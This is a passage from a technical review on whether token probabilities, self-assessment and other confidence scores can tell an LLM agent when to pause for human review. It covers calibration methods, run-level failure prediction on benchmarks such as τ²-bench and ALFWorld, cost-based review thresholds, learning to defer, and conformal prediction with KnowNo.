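A designer might instead look for doubt in the reasoning before the model settles on an answer, though the transition is brief. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that in most cases a single sentence takes the model from almost no probability on its final answer to near certainty. One Gemma 4 model often reached that point after 13–23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Checking at the first mention of the answer may be too late, because *TERMINATOR* (2026) found that token confidence spikes there. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) found that when confidence is averaged over all the reasoning, much of the score reflects the reasoning's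 length.

### Rescaling the probabilities

Temperature scaling is the simplest repair. The software divides the model's logits, the raw scores behind its probabilities, by a number *T*, which the developer fits on held-out cases with known outcomes. With two options, this changes a probability *p* to

p′ = p^(1/T) ÷ (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

Setting *T* = 2 lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.909 and a probability of 0.90 to 0.75. If the software rescales the score but not the distribution it samples from, the agent's actions and accuracy stay the same.

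Rescaling cannot improve the ranking because, like Platt scaling, it keeps the scores in the same order. With more than two options, or several tokens, a few cases can swap places, but rescaling still adds no information about which answers are right. If an agent gives every cancellation a probability of 0.99 and 90% of them are right, a temperature of about 2.1 changes each score to 0.90. The scores are then perfectly calibrated, but they are all the same, so they don't help in choosing which cancellations to review.

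*Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o Mini, now an old model, had a raw confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o on 22.7%. Recalibration brought the average calibration error below 5% on most tests, but no threshold can separate right from wrong answers that all score 1.0. Scores just below 1.0 can still be ranked, with 0.9999 above 0.995, if the software keeps enough digits. However, the results for the reasoning-trained image model suggest that such small differences often mean little.

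A more flexible correction can do worse. Ma and colleagues trained a classifier to predict correctness from the token statistics of their GRPO model. Its AUROC averaged 0.575 across the five mathematics tests, compared with 0.749 for the uncorrected probabilities.

### Training for calibration

Improving the ranking takes new information, which a change in training can supply. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes RLCR, a method in which the model writes an answer and then a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward combines correctness with a penalty equal to the squared gap between *q* and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). This penalty is lowest on average when the stated confidence matches the model's actual accuracy. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time has an average penalty of 0.24 if it states 0.6, and 0.39 if it states 0.99.

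Ma and colleagues compared RLCR with CCGSPG and their own method, DCPO, on Qwen3-8B. CCGSPG adjusts the GRPO updates according to the model's token-based confidence. DCPO rewards the reasoning and answer for being correct, and separately rewards the stated confidence for being close to a target, which combines the outcome of that answer with the share of right answers in its group. Each reward affects only its own part's tokens. Accuracy and calibration error in the table are averages over the five mathematics tests, and AUROC is for MATH-500, a set of 500 problems.

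| Training | Source of confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | Token probabilities | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.743 |
| GRPO | Token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.726 |
| GRPO | Stated number | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.475 |
| CCGSPG | Token probabilities | 57.6% | 0.230 | 0.853 |
| RLCR | Stated number | 56.5% | 0.139 | 0.782 |
| DCPO | Stated number | 60.8% | 0.128 | 0.861 |

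The most relevant row for a token-level trigger is CCGSPG, which made the token probabilities much better at ranking but lowered accuracy by 2.8 points. DCPO did not lower accuracy, but it corrects the confidence that the model states in writing, not the token probabilities. RLCR's accuracy is 3.9 points below that of ordinary GRPO, but only 0.9 points below that of a GRPO model that also had to state its confidence.

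Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration conflict as training goals when a model is overconfident but more confident when it is right. Making right responses more likely also raises the model's average confidence, while calibration requires confidence to fall. The training algorithm also affects calibration. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict chance events, using a proper scoring rule as the reward. GRPO still made the models highly overconfident because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Two algorithms without that step produced well-calibrated models.

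Yaldiz and colleagues trained the decision token separately to improve its calibration. Their method trains all the other tokens with GRPO, but trains the decision token towards certainty when the answer is right and towards an even split over the options when it is wrong. For Qwen3-8B on CommonsenseQA, calibration error fell from 0.148 with GRPO to 0.106, and accuracy fell from 83.8% to 82.4%. Across all models and tasks, accuracy changes ranged from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 2.5. The paper does not report AUROC, so it is unclear how much better the decision token's probabilities rank right decisions above wrong ones.

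None of the tests by Kadavath, Yaldiz or Ma and their colleagues involved an agent that calls tools over many steps. Temperature scaling would be easy to try on such an agent, given access to the probabilities and a set of steps labelled good or bad. The training methods also require control of the model's weights, which most companies that rent a model don't have. These methods would also be harder to adapt to agents. Each answer to a mathematics problem can be marked right or wrong, but an agent's run gives one result for dozens of steps, which doesn't show how confident the agent should have been at each step.

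## How well step scores predict that an agent will fail

The direct way to test a trigger is to label every step of many runs as good or bad and compare the labels with the scores. Few such labels exist: Oh and colleagues surveyed 44 agent benchmarks and found only four that judge every step. Most of the others record only whether the whole run succeeded. Researchers therefore combine the scores of a run's steps into one number and test whether it predicts the run's outcome. This tests a trigger only indirectly, because a trigger has to flag individual steps.

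### Combining the steps of a run

The common rules use the mean confidence over all steps, the lowest confidence, or the confidence of the first or last step. Suppose the kettle run has five steps. Confidence is 0.55 at the third, where the agent picks the order, and 0.95 at the other four. In a second run, the agent makes no risky choice but could have worded every message differently, so confidence is 0.85 at all five steps.

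| Rule | Run with one doubtful choice | Run with loose wording |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Minimum | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| First step | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Product | 0.448 | 0.444 |

Only the minimum ranks the first run as riskier, and it would rank the two runs in the wrong order if the harmless run contained a single very oddly worded message.

Probability theory favours multiplying the step scores, or equivalently adding their negative logarithms. Oh and colleagues show that the uncertainty of a whole run is the sum of the uncertainties of its parts. Those parts include the customer's messages and the tools' output, but the agent's token probabilities cover only what the agent writes. The agent's model could also compute a probability for each customer message. When Oh and colleagues tried this in a simulation where another language model played the customer,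 the agent's probabilities differed widely from those of the model that wrote the messages. Like sequence probability, the sum also penalises length, and dividing it by the number of steps gives the mean again.

More elaborate rules are meant to model how uncertainty spreads from one step to the next. SAUP, a method from 2025, weights each step's uncertainty according to the agent's situation and takes the root mean square, so a few very uncertain steps count for more. Bouchard and Chauhan built several such rules, some of which gave more weight to steps where the conversation had drifted from the original request or a tool's result had little to do with the action. The best of these rules had an average AUROC of 0.434 across 15 combinations of model and customer-service domain, compared with 0.53 for the sequence probability of the last step alone. SAUP itself might do better, since it also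 uses the agent's reasoning and, in one version, labels that Bouchard and Chauhan's recordings lacked.

### Why calibrated steps do not make a calibrated run

A developer who has managed to calibrate the confidence of each step might hope to multiply the steps together and get the chance that the run succeeds. The coin example from Lin and colleagues rules this out, because the product ignores any link between the steps. For two steps, the exact answer is

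P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each step succeeds and ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. When both chances are 0.5, as with the coin, a correlation of 1 gives 0.5, a correlation of 0 gives 0.25, and a correlation of −1 gives 0. Calibrating each step separately tells the developer nothing about ρ. (The formula also assumes that a run succeeds only if every step does. An agent that can retry a failed tool call breaks that assumption.)

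Lin and colleagues measured the error from multiplying step success rates on ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores such as finding and moving objects. The simulator includes an expert planner that gives the number of actions remaining, so they counted a step as good if it did not make the remaining plan longer. Over 20 steps, the product of the step success rates was 49.0%, but 62.2% of runs had no bad steps. Over 50 steps, the product was 13.9% and the true share was 27.4%. Multiplying made the agent look less reliable than it was because good steps tend to occur together in the same runs.

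Multiplying the agent's stated confidence in each step can err in the other direction. In a second experiment, a model answered chains of four unrelated questions and stated its confidence in each answer. The calibration error was between 0.16 and 0.20 for single answers and between 0.36 and 0.53 for whole chains. Nearly all of this came from overconfidence that compounded with each multiplication. In the one condition where errors were correlated, the correlation had about a tenth as much effect as the overconfidence.

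### Forecasts made during a run

One can avoid multiplying by asking the agent at every step how likely the whole run is to succeed. Lin and colleagues did this on ALFWorld and on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. For each step, they compared the average forecast with the success rate of the runs that reached that step. The agents stated these forecasts as numbers, so the results do not describe token probabilities directly. A positive gap in the table means the forecasts were too high on average.

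| Task and model | Runs that succeeded | Gap early in the run | Gap late in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 65.7% | −0.096 | +0.286 |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.7% | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 51.4% | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| ALFWorld, Llama 3.1 8B | 31.7% | +0.301 | +0.832 |

All four agents were far too optimistic late in the run, though the late figure for Gemini is based on only 13 forecasts. On ALFWorld, successful runs finish early and failing ones continue towards the 50-step limit, so the runs still going near the end are mostly failures. The agents did not lower their forecasts enough to reflect that.

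Calibration error averaged over all steps hides this drift, because the forecasts are too pessimistic at early steps and too optimistic at late ones, and the two errors offset each other. For Qwen2.5-32B on HotpotQA, the overall calibration error was 0.125. Fitting one correction curve to all the forecasts reduced it to 0.028 but left the gaps at late steps almost unchanged. A team that recalibrates its agent this way could believe it had solved the problem while the forecasts were still wrong at late steps, where a warning matters most.

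A simpler way to predict failure is to count the steps taken so far. On ALFWorld, the step count predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.755 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.768 for Llama. The stated forecasts reached only 0.533 and 0.293, so Llama was generally more optimistic about the runs that failed than about those that succeeded. The running product of step confidences did better than the forecasts, at 0.732 and 0.662, but it shrinks with every step, so it is partly a step count. On HotpotQA, where most runs are about three steps long, counting steps was nearly useless (0.562 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.495 for Gemini), and Gemini's forecasts ranked its runs clearly better than the count did.

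### Token scores compared with self-assessment and repeated runs

Bouchard and Chauhan ran the broadest test of token scores on agents, using five models: GPT-4o mini, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3. Each model attempted 200 multi-step tasks from BFCL-v4, which tests whether models call software tools correctly, and the airline (50), retail (114) and telecom (114) tasks from τ²-bench. Success rates ranged from 5% to 80%.

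Combining three token scores (sequence probability, its length-normalised form, and average entropy) with four rules (first, mean, minimum and last) across 20 pairs of model and dataset gave 240 AUROCs. Of these, 91 were below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. If the scores were pure noise, half would fall below 0.5, so 91 is slightly better than noise. But in 21 cases the whole 95% confidence interval lay below 0.5, and noise would produce only about six such cases. So in some settings the scores do tend to rate successful runs as more likely to fail than failed ones. Of the 21 cases, 15 were on telecom.

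The results depended heavily on the rule for combining step scores. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom, the sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.725 with the mean, 0.50 with the minimum, 0.42 with the last step and 0.228 with the first. No rule was best in every case. The next table covers only the length-normalised probability for GPT-4o mini.

| Rule | BFCL-v4 | Airline | Telecom | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
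| First step | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Minimum | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Last step | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

A company that tuned its agent on retail would choose the minimum step score. If it then moved the same agent to telecom, that score would rank most failures as safer than most successes, so setting aside the least confident runs would leave a lower success rate among the rest than setting aside runs at random. GPT-4o mini succeeded on only 12 telecom tasks, but the confidence intervals for the first step and the minimum are still far apart.

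The study compared token scores with self-assessment and repeated sampling. In self-assessment, the model reads the transcript up to its last action and judges whether it succeeded. One version uses the probability the model gives to the word "True", so it also needs token probabilities, and the other asks the model for a number. Repeated sampling compares the original run with three new ones. The software can ask a separate model whether the outcomes match, compare which tools the runs used, or compare their final messages.

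Bouchard and Chauhan take each family's best score in every setting and average them, which gives 0.628 for token scores, 0.691 for self-assessment and 0.705 for agreement on tools. This makes the token scores look better than they would in practice, because a company would have to choose one of the dozen variants before seeing the results. A fairer comparison uses the same method throughout and averages its scores over the 15 combinations of model and τ²-bench domain.

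| Method, fixed in advance | Average AUROC | Extra cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Best single token score (sequence probability of the last step) | 0.53 | None |
| Self-assessment, probability of "True" | 0.59 | One pass over the transcript |
| Number of turns in the run | 0.66 | None |
| Agreement of outcomes, as judged by another model | 0.68 | Three more runs and three judgements |

The number of turns beat the best fixed token score by a wide margin, without extra computation. Like the inputs to every other score here, it is known only when the run is over. The model's own probabilities did better on BFCL-v4, where average entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.64 over the five models and the probability of "True" had 0.79.

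Neither of the more expensive families was reliable everywhere. On airline tasks, the probability of "True" scored between 0.23 and 0.66, depending on the model. Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 both succeeded on 74% of those tasks, but Qwen3.5-9B judged its own work worse than chance (0.36) and MiniMax-M3 somewhat better than chance (0.66), so a capable agent is not necessarily a good judge of its own work. Agreement of outcomes scored 0.868 for Qwen3.5-9B on airline tasks but only 0.342 for GPT-4o mini on telecom tasks, where 89% of runs failed. Runs can agree because the agent makes the same mistake each time. Across τ²-bench, the judge found matching outcomes in 95% of pairs where both runs succeeded and in 40% of pairs where both failed.

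Sampling only the next action, which is possible even in a live shop, predicted failure weakly. On the airline tasks, agreement between GPT-4o mini's sampled and actual actions predicted failure with an AUROC of at most 0.588. Much of the value of repeating a run seems to come from seeing how each run ends.

Most of these differences are uncertain. The confidence intervals are typically ±0.10 in settings with at least 20 successes and 20 failures, and ±0.17 in the eight settings with fewer, so a gap of 0.05 between two methods in one setting is little evidence that one is better. Bouchard and Chauhan also computed all the scores after the runs had ended. The mean and minimum over a whole run can't be known partway through it, and they didn't test whether acting on a score improved the outcome.

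Oh and colleagues got similar results with two larger models. They averaged the negative log probability and the entropy of each run's actions and tested how well the averages predicted failure on τ²-bench.

| Model and domain | Success rate | Negative log probability | Entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 50.9% | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 51.7% | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
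| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 44.7% | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 96.5% | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

The two highest token AUROCs are in the last row, which has too few failures for them to be reliable. The correlation between token scores and outcome was statistically significant only for GPT-4.1 on telecom. The paper also plots average uncertainty over the course of a run, which is closer to what a trigger would use. The curves for successful and failed runs did not separate usefully, and in telecom, uncertainty fell faster towards the end of the failed runs. A trigger that fires when uncertainty rises would have missed many of them. The paper suggests that averaging fails because it ignores what the agent learns during the run. For example, the agent may be rightly uncertain at one step, then resolve that uncertainty by asking the customer a question.

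### Hard tasks and failing runs

Some published predictors of agent failure do much better than this, with AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) argues that such figures may mostly reflect which tasks are hard. This argument also applies to low figures.

The paper's example uses two tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source software. Both come from Django, a framework for building websites. An agent attempts each task ten times, succeeding nine times on the first task and once on the second. A predictor that uses no data from the runs could give every attempt at the first task a failure score of 0.1 and every attempt at the second a score of 0.9.

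The 20 runs contain ten failures and ten successes, which make 100 pairs of one failure and one success. In 81 pairs, the failure is on the hard task and the success is on the easy task, and the predictor ranks them correctly. In one pair, the failure is on the easy task and the success is on the hard task, and the predictor ranks them incorrectly. In the other 18 pairs, both runs are on the same task, so they tie and each pair counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9) ÷ 100, or 0.90. Within either task, however, the AUROC is exactly 0.5, so the predictor is no help in telling which attempts at the hard task will succeed.

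With two tasks, 18% of the pairs compare runs of the same task. With hundreds of tasks almost none do. The overall AUROC is a weighted average:

AUROC over all runs = *w* × (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − *w*) × (AUROC between tasks)

where *w* is the share of pairs that come from the same task and the same model. In a collection with ten attempts at each of 500 tasks, *w* was 0.00068. A monitor there could go from guessing to perfect at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task, and its overall AUROC would rise by only 0.0003.

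Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found the same structure in τ²-bench. They predicted each run's outcome from the failure rate of the same agent's other attempts at the task, and the median AUROC across 18 combinations of domain, model and set-up was 0.855. Bouchard and Chauhan computed token scores for only one run per task, so every pair behind their AUROCs compares two different tasks. Their data therefore cannot show whether a token score separates good attempts from bad ones at the same request. An AUROC of 0.7 in their tables may mean only that the model writes less fluently when the customer's request is complicated, and a score with an AUROC of 0.4 might still separate attempts at the same request.

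Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task to measure how much information monitors get from the run itself. Their largest dataset contains about 80,000 coding runs by three Llama 3 models. They trained predictors on what was visible after a fixed number of steps.

| Information available | AUROC over all runs | AUROC within the same task |
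|---|---|---|
| First 2 steps | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 steps | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 steps | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 steps | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Only the task's past failure rate | 0.945 | 0.500 |

Early in a run, the predictors barely distinguished attempts that would fail from those that would succeed. They improved as the run went on. Among runs that lasted at least ten steps, the figure rose from 0.509 after one step to 0.598 after ten, so the improvement was not only due to short runs dropping out.

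These were weak agents by current standards. On 67,000 runs by the stronger Qwen3-Coder-480B, the AUROC within tasks stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from the second step to the twentieth, while the AUROC over all runs was about 0.66. In a third collection, which covers 17 models, failures were harder to predict for more capable models. The AUROC within tasks was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The models differ in other ways, so capability may not be the cause. But if the pattern holds, monitors will be least accurate on the most capable agents, which are the ones companies most want to use.

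Some published results look better than they should because the evaluation uses information from later in the run. Testing a monitor a quarter of the way through each run effectively reveals how long the run will last, and failed runs often differ in length from successful ones. One monitor scored 0.630 at the quarter mark but 0.566 at a fixed step, where about as much of the run was available to it.

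### Which of these monitors used token probabilities

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues do not describe any of their monitors as using token probabilities. Their own predictors used features such as message lengths, error messages, repeated actions, the variety of tools and the words in the text. A rebuilt version of a published monitor, Automata, reduced each run to a sequence of activity types and had a within-task AUROC of 0.507 after one step. They also ran two monitors released by other researchers but do not specify their inputs. EarlyEval scored between 0.45 and 0.52 through the first five steps and stayed below 0.58 through the end of the run. The other, which looks for abnormal runs, reached 0.55 to 0.57 late in the run.

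The measure in the study closest to a token score is a probe on the model's hidden states, the internal activations from which the model computes its token probabilities. Simple classifiers were trained to predict failure from the activations at the last token the agent had written after one, three, five and ten steps. Within the same task, their average AUROC was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other, where 0.5 is chance. Classifiers could identify the agent's software project almost perfectly from the same activations, so they were able to extract information that the activations contained.

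This makes it less likely that token probabilities give a strong early signal of whether an individual run will fail, but it doesn't rule one out. A probe at the end of a message could miss an uncertain digit in the middle of a tool call, which a token score would cover. The deciding experiment would run an agent ten times on each task, record the probabilities of its action tokens, and compare successful and failed attempts at the same task. None of the studies discussed here has done this.

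### Choosing tasks to watch or moments to pause

Knowing which tasks are hard is still useful. In replays of recorded runs with a budget of 2 million tokens, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that an agent solved 53 tasks when it worked through all of them in turn, and 162 when it focused on those it was most likely to solve, based on another model's results. Adding a monitor that stopped unpromising runs after five steps gave no improvement at any budget. In simulations, stopping runs early helped only when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached 0.84 to 0.93, and the real monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55.

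Those last figures apply to abandoning a run. A person who reviews a step can let a good run continue, so a weaker signal might justify a review, though 0.55 is very weak.

The evidence supports using scores to decide which tasks people should watch, provided the company has tested the score and the combining rule on its own model and its own kind of task. If runs with duplicate orders tend to score badly and fail often, the shop can require a person to approve every cancellation on such accounts, even if the score can't identify which cancellation is wrong. But the shop could probably reach the same policy from its records. In the collection of 17 models, the failure rate of a model's other attempts at the same task predicted outcomes with an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.726 for features of the current run and 0.923 for both together. Token scores would add most on new kinds of task,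 where there is no history.

The evidence does not support using step scores to choose when to pause an agent. The tests measure how well scores predict the outcomes of whole runs, and a run-level average could hide a score that works well at single steps, so the idea remains largely untested at the level where a trigger would operate. The little step-level evidence available comes from the ALFWorld runs of Lin and colleagues, and it is discouraging. When Llama made its first bad move, its stated confidence in that action averaged 0.844. That is roughly its usual level, since about 96% of its steps were good and its confidence was typically 11 to 13 points below its real success rate.

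A warning would also have to come early to be of much use. The first bad step came on average a fifth of the way through the run for Llama and about a third of the way for Qwen3.5-9B, and after it the agents completed the task in only 8% and 10% of cases, respectively. But in the coding runs, monitors were worst at predicting from the early steps which attempts would fail.

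## Setting the threshold: costs, base rates and guarantees

### When a review is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that a step is wrong, *L* the loss if it goes ahead, *r* the chance that the reviewer catches the error, and *c* the cost of a review. Without a review, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With a review, the company pays *c* and still loses *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L* on average, because the reviewer misses some errors. The agent should pause when the second total is smaller, which simplifies to

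p × L × r > c, or p > c ÷ (L × r)

Suppose cancelling the wrong kettle order costs the shop $30, a review costs $1 of staff time, and the reviewer catches two thirds of errors. The agent should then pause whenever the chance of error exceeds 5%. With the same reviewer, the threshold moves a long way with the stakes:

| Action | Loss if wrong | Pause when the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|
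| Sending a clumsily worded message | $1 | Never |
| Sending the wrong return label | $3 | 50% |
| Cancelling the wrong kettle order | $30 | 5% |
| Refunding $600 to the wrong customer | $600 | 0.25% |

A score can change the decision only in the middle rows. Reviewing the message is never worthwhile. For the refund, the threshold for review is a one-in-400 chance of error, and the shop would need thousands of labelled refunds to check whether a score can identify those below it. The shop would do better to review every large refund and ignore the score.

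The loss from an unreviewed action should include damage to the rest of the run. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this in a simple model where each unreviewed action does more harm as the share of unreviewed actions grows. If that harm starts at about a third of the cost of a review, the best policy is to review 22% of actions, and if it starts at 80% of the cost, the best policy is to review 92%. These figures illustrate the model and don't come from data.

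The basic rule also assumes that reviewers never spoil a good step. If they wrongly change 1% of good steps, and each wrong change causes the same loss as a bad step, the threshold rises from 5% to 6.4% for the kettle order and from 0.25% to 1.7% for the refund, so the reviewer's mistakes can matter more than the reviewer's time for expensive actions.

Handing over to a stronger model changes how the threshold is calculated, because that model then finishes the task. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, the agent at its last step hands over when its estimated chance of success falls below *q* − *γ*/*L*, where *q* is the stronger model's chance of success and *γ* is the cost of the handover. The threshold is higher earlier in the run, since a handover also saves the cost of the agent's remaining steps. *CATWAY* (2026) has a robot act when its confidence is above one threshold, refuse when it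 is below a second, lower threshold, and ask a person in between.

A weak reviewer has opposite effects depending on the company's goal. Under the cost rule, a lower catch rate raises the threshold, so the agent pauses less often. But if the company has promised a fixed level of reliability, it has to review more cases, because each review adds less to overall reliability. *READY or Not* (2026) calculated this second effect for 496 deployment policies. Lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases sent to a person by 23 percentage points, to 76%. At 80%, 311 of the policies sent every case to review. Both calculations need a catch rate, which depends on how reviewers actually behave, as a later section describes.

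### The reject option and learning to defer

Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) derived the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to answer. If an error has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of *c*, the system should decline when the probability that its best answer is correct is at or below 1 − *c*. This is the cost rule above with a perfect reviewer and losses measured in units of one error.

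With *c* = 0.2, the system answers when its best answer has a probability above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. A trigger therefore needs accurate probabilities only near its threshold. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets *c* vary from case to case, which gives the moving threshold in the table.

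*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. An agent could similarly have a separate threshold for each tool, fitted to past cases, so that overconfidence in refunds doesn't affect the threshold for cancellations. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) adds that a system may need to decline a case because it is ambiguous or because it is unlike anything in the training data. The kettle order is ambiguous, and token probabilities may at least reflect that kind of doubt.

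A company could also put the costs in the prompt and let the model decide when to escalate. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models on tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals. For each case, the prompt stated how accurate a simple prediction rule had been on similar cases. The paper then estimated the stated accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This threshold was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and above 100% for Llama 3.3 70B, so Llama would usually escalate even if the stated accuracy were perfect. Neither model size nor model family predicted the threshold.

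When an error costs four times as much as a review, the correct threshold is 75%. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice in 62.0% of cases without cost information, 63.9% when the prompt stated the cost ratio, and 78.8% when it could also reason first. After fine-tuning on worked examples of the calculation, it was right almost every time when the prompt stated the accuracy. When the prompt didn't, the model made up a figure and was right about 84% of the time. Ordinary software can do the arithmetic perfectly, so the hard part is estimating *p*.

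Learning to defer extends Chow's rule by taking into account how good the person is at each case. An uncertain model should keep a case if the person would only be guessing. Mozannar and Sontag tested this in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), using small photographs in 100 categories. Their simulated expert was right 94% of the time in some categories and guessed at random in the rest. When the expert knew between 30 and 90 categories, a system that learned when to defer was on average 1.6 percentage points more accurate than one that deferred on low confidence. Outside that range, the two did about equally well.

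In the cost rule, *r* differs between steps. A reviewer may well catch the wrong cancellation if they can see that the customer's last five orders all went to the home address, but can't if they see only two order numbers. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil et al., 2026) trains a system to choose both the expert and the information the expert receives, and penalizes it for each. These methods need records of how reviewers decided past cases, which a company starting to use an agent won't have.

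### How many alarms are justified

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps, 10 of them bad, and the trigger has a false-alarm rate of 5%. The trigger will raise about 50 false alarms on the 990 good steps. The number of bad steps it catches depends on the score.

AUROC alone doesn't fix the detection rate, so the calculation needs an assumption about how the scores are distributed. The equal-variance normal model assumes that the scores of good and bad steps follow two bell curves of the same width, with centres *d* standard deviations apart. Then

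AUROC = Φ(d ÷ √2) and detection rate = Φ(d − 1.645)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, and 1.645 is the threshold that 5% of good steps exceed. An AUROC of 0.70 corresponds to *d* = 0.74 and a detection rate of 18%. An AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to *d* = 1.81 and a detection rate of 57%.

| AUROC | Bad steps caught, of 10 | False alarms | Precision if 1% of steps are bad | If 5% are bad | If 10% are bad | If 30% are bad |
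|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.5 | 50 | 1% | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| 0.70 | 1.8 | 50 | 4% | 16% | 29% | 61% |
| 0.90 | 5.7 | 50 | 10% | 37% | 56% | 83% |

With an AUROC of 0.70, the reviewer sees about 2 bad steps and about 50 false alarms. Even with an AUROC of 0.90, which is much better than token scores usually achieve on agents, nine in ten alarms are false. For half the alarms to be correct at that AUROC, the threshold would have to be so strict that the trigger caught only about one of the ten bad steps.

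Precision rises quickly as errors become more common. A score that is nearly useless when 1% of steps are bad gives mostly justified alarms when 30% are. Improving an agent therefore makes a larger share of its alarms false. If a new model cuts bad steps from 5% to 1% and the score's AUROC stays at 0.90, precision falls from 37% to 10%.

A trigger with low precision can still save more than it costs. In the cost rule, precision replaces *p* for the flagged steps as a group. If every step were a kettle cancellation, each justified alarm would save $20 on average (two thirds of $30), and every alarm, justified or not, would cost $1. Per 1,000 steps, the trigger with an AUROC of 0.70 would lose about $15, and the one with an AUROC of 0.90 would gain about $58.

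The 5% false-alarm rate was arbitrary, and a company could instead choose the threshold that saves the most money. At its best threshold, the weaker score raises only about five alarms per 1,000 steps, catches about one bad step in every 3,000 steps, and saves less than $2 per 1,000 steps. The stronger score raises about 39 alarms per 1,000 steps, catches five bad steps and saves about $60. Without review, errors cost $300 per 1,000 steps, so the weaker score is hardly worth installing for this action. If each error costs $600, reviewing every step saves money even without a score, since each review saves $4 on average and costs $1.

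Real uncertainty scores don't follow neat bell curves. Two scores with the same AUROC can catch very different numbers of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate, so a company should measure how many errors a score catches at the threshold it plans to use.

### Conformal prediction and KnowNo

The cost rule needs a trustworthy probability of error. Conformal prediction works without one, using past cases to set a threshold with a guaranteed success rate, however poor the model's probabilities are. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-known application to language models that act, a system for robots called KnowNo, which was built on Google's PaLM 2 model.

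In one example, a person asks a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. KnowNo proceeds as follows:

1. The model writes four candidate actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". Each option gets a letter.
2. The model has to choose the correct option by writing one letter. The probabilities of the five letters become the scores. Because every answer is one token long, length and wording no longer distort them.
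3. Before deployment, the researchers collect 400 example tasks and label the correct option in each. For each task they compute a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option.
4. They choose an acceptable failure rate ε, say 15%, sort the 400 scores from lowest to highest, and take the one at position 401 × 0.85, rounded up, which is the 341st. This value is the quantile, q̂.
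5. For a new task, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q̂. These form the prediction set.
6. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If more than one is left, it asks the person to choose.

In the example, the cut-off is 0.21. The plastic bowl has a probability of 0.44 and the metal bowl 0.41, while two options involving waste bins have 0.08 and 0.03. Only the bowls exceed the cut-off, so both stay in the set and the robot asks which one to use. It would also ask about the two kettle orders, which have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.43.

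The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new task comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its nonconformity score is equally likely to fall at any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls among the lowest 341 is therefore at least 341/401, or just over 85%, and whenever it does, the correct option is in the prediction set. In symbols,

P(correct option is in the prediction set) ≥ 1 − ε

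This probability is an average over new tasks and possible choices of the 400 examples, so an unlucky set of examples could give a lower success rate. Ren and colleagues therefore also use a stricter guarantee, which holds for at least 99% of possible calibration sets. Meeting a 15% failure limit under this guarantee with 400 examples requires calibrating to a failure rate of about 11%.

Even if the correct option is in the set, we have to assume that the person always picks it before we can conclude that the robot does the right thing. If the correct answer is "an option not listed here", the person has to supply the action.

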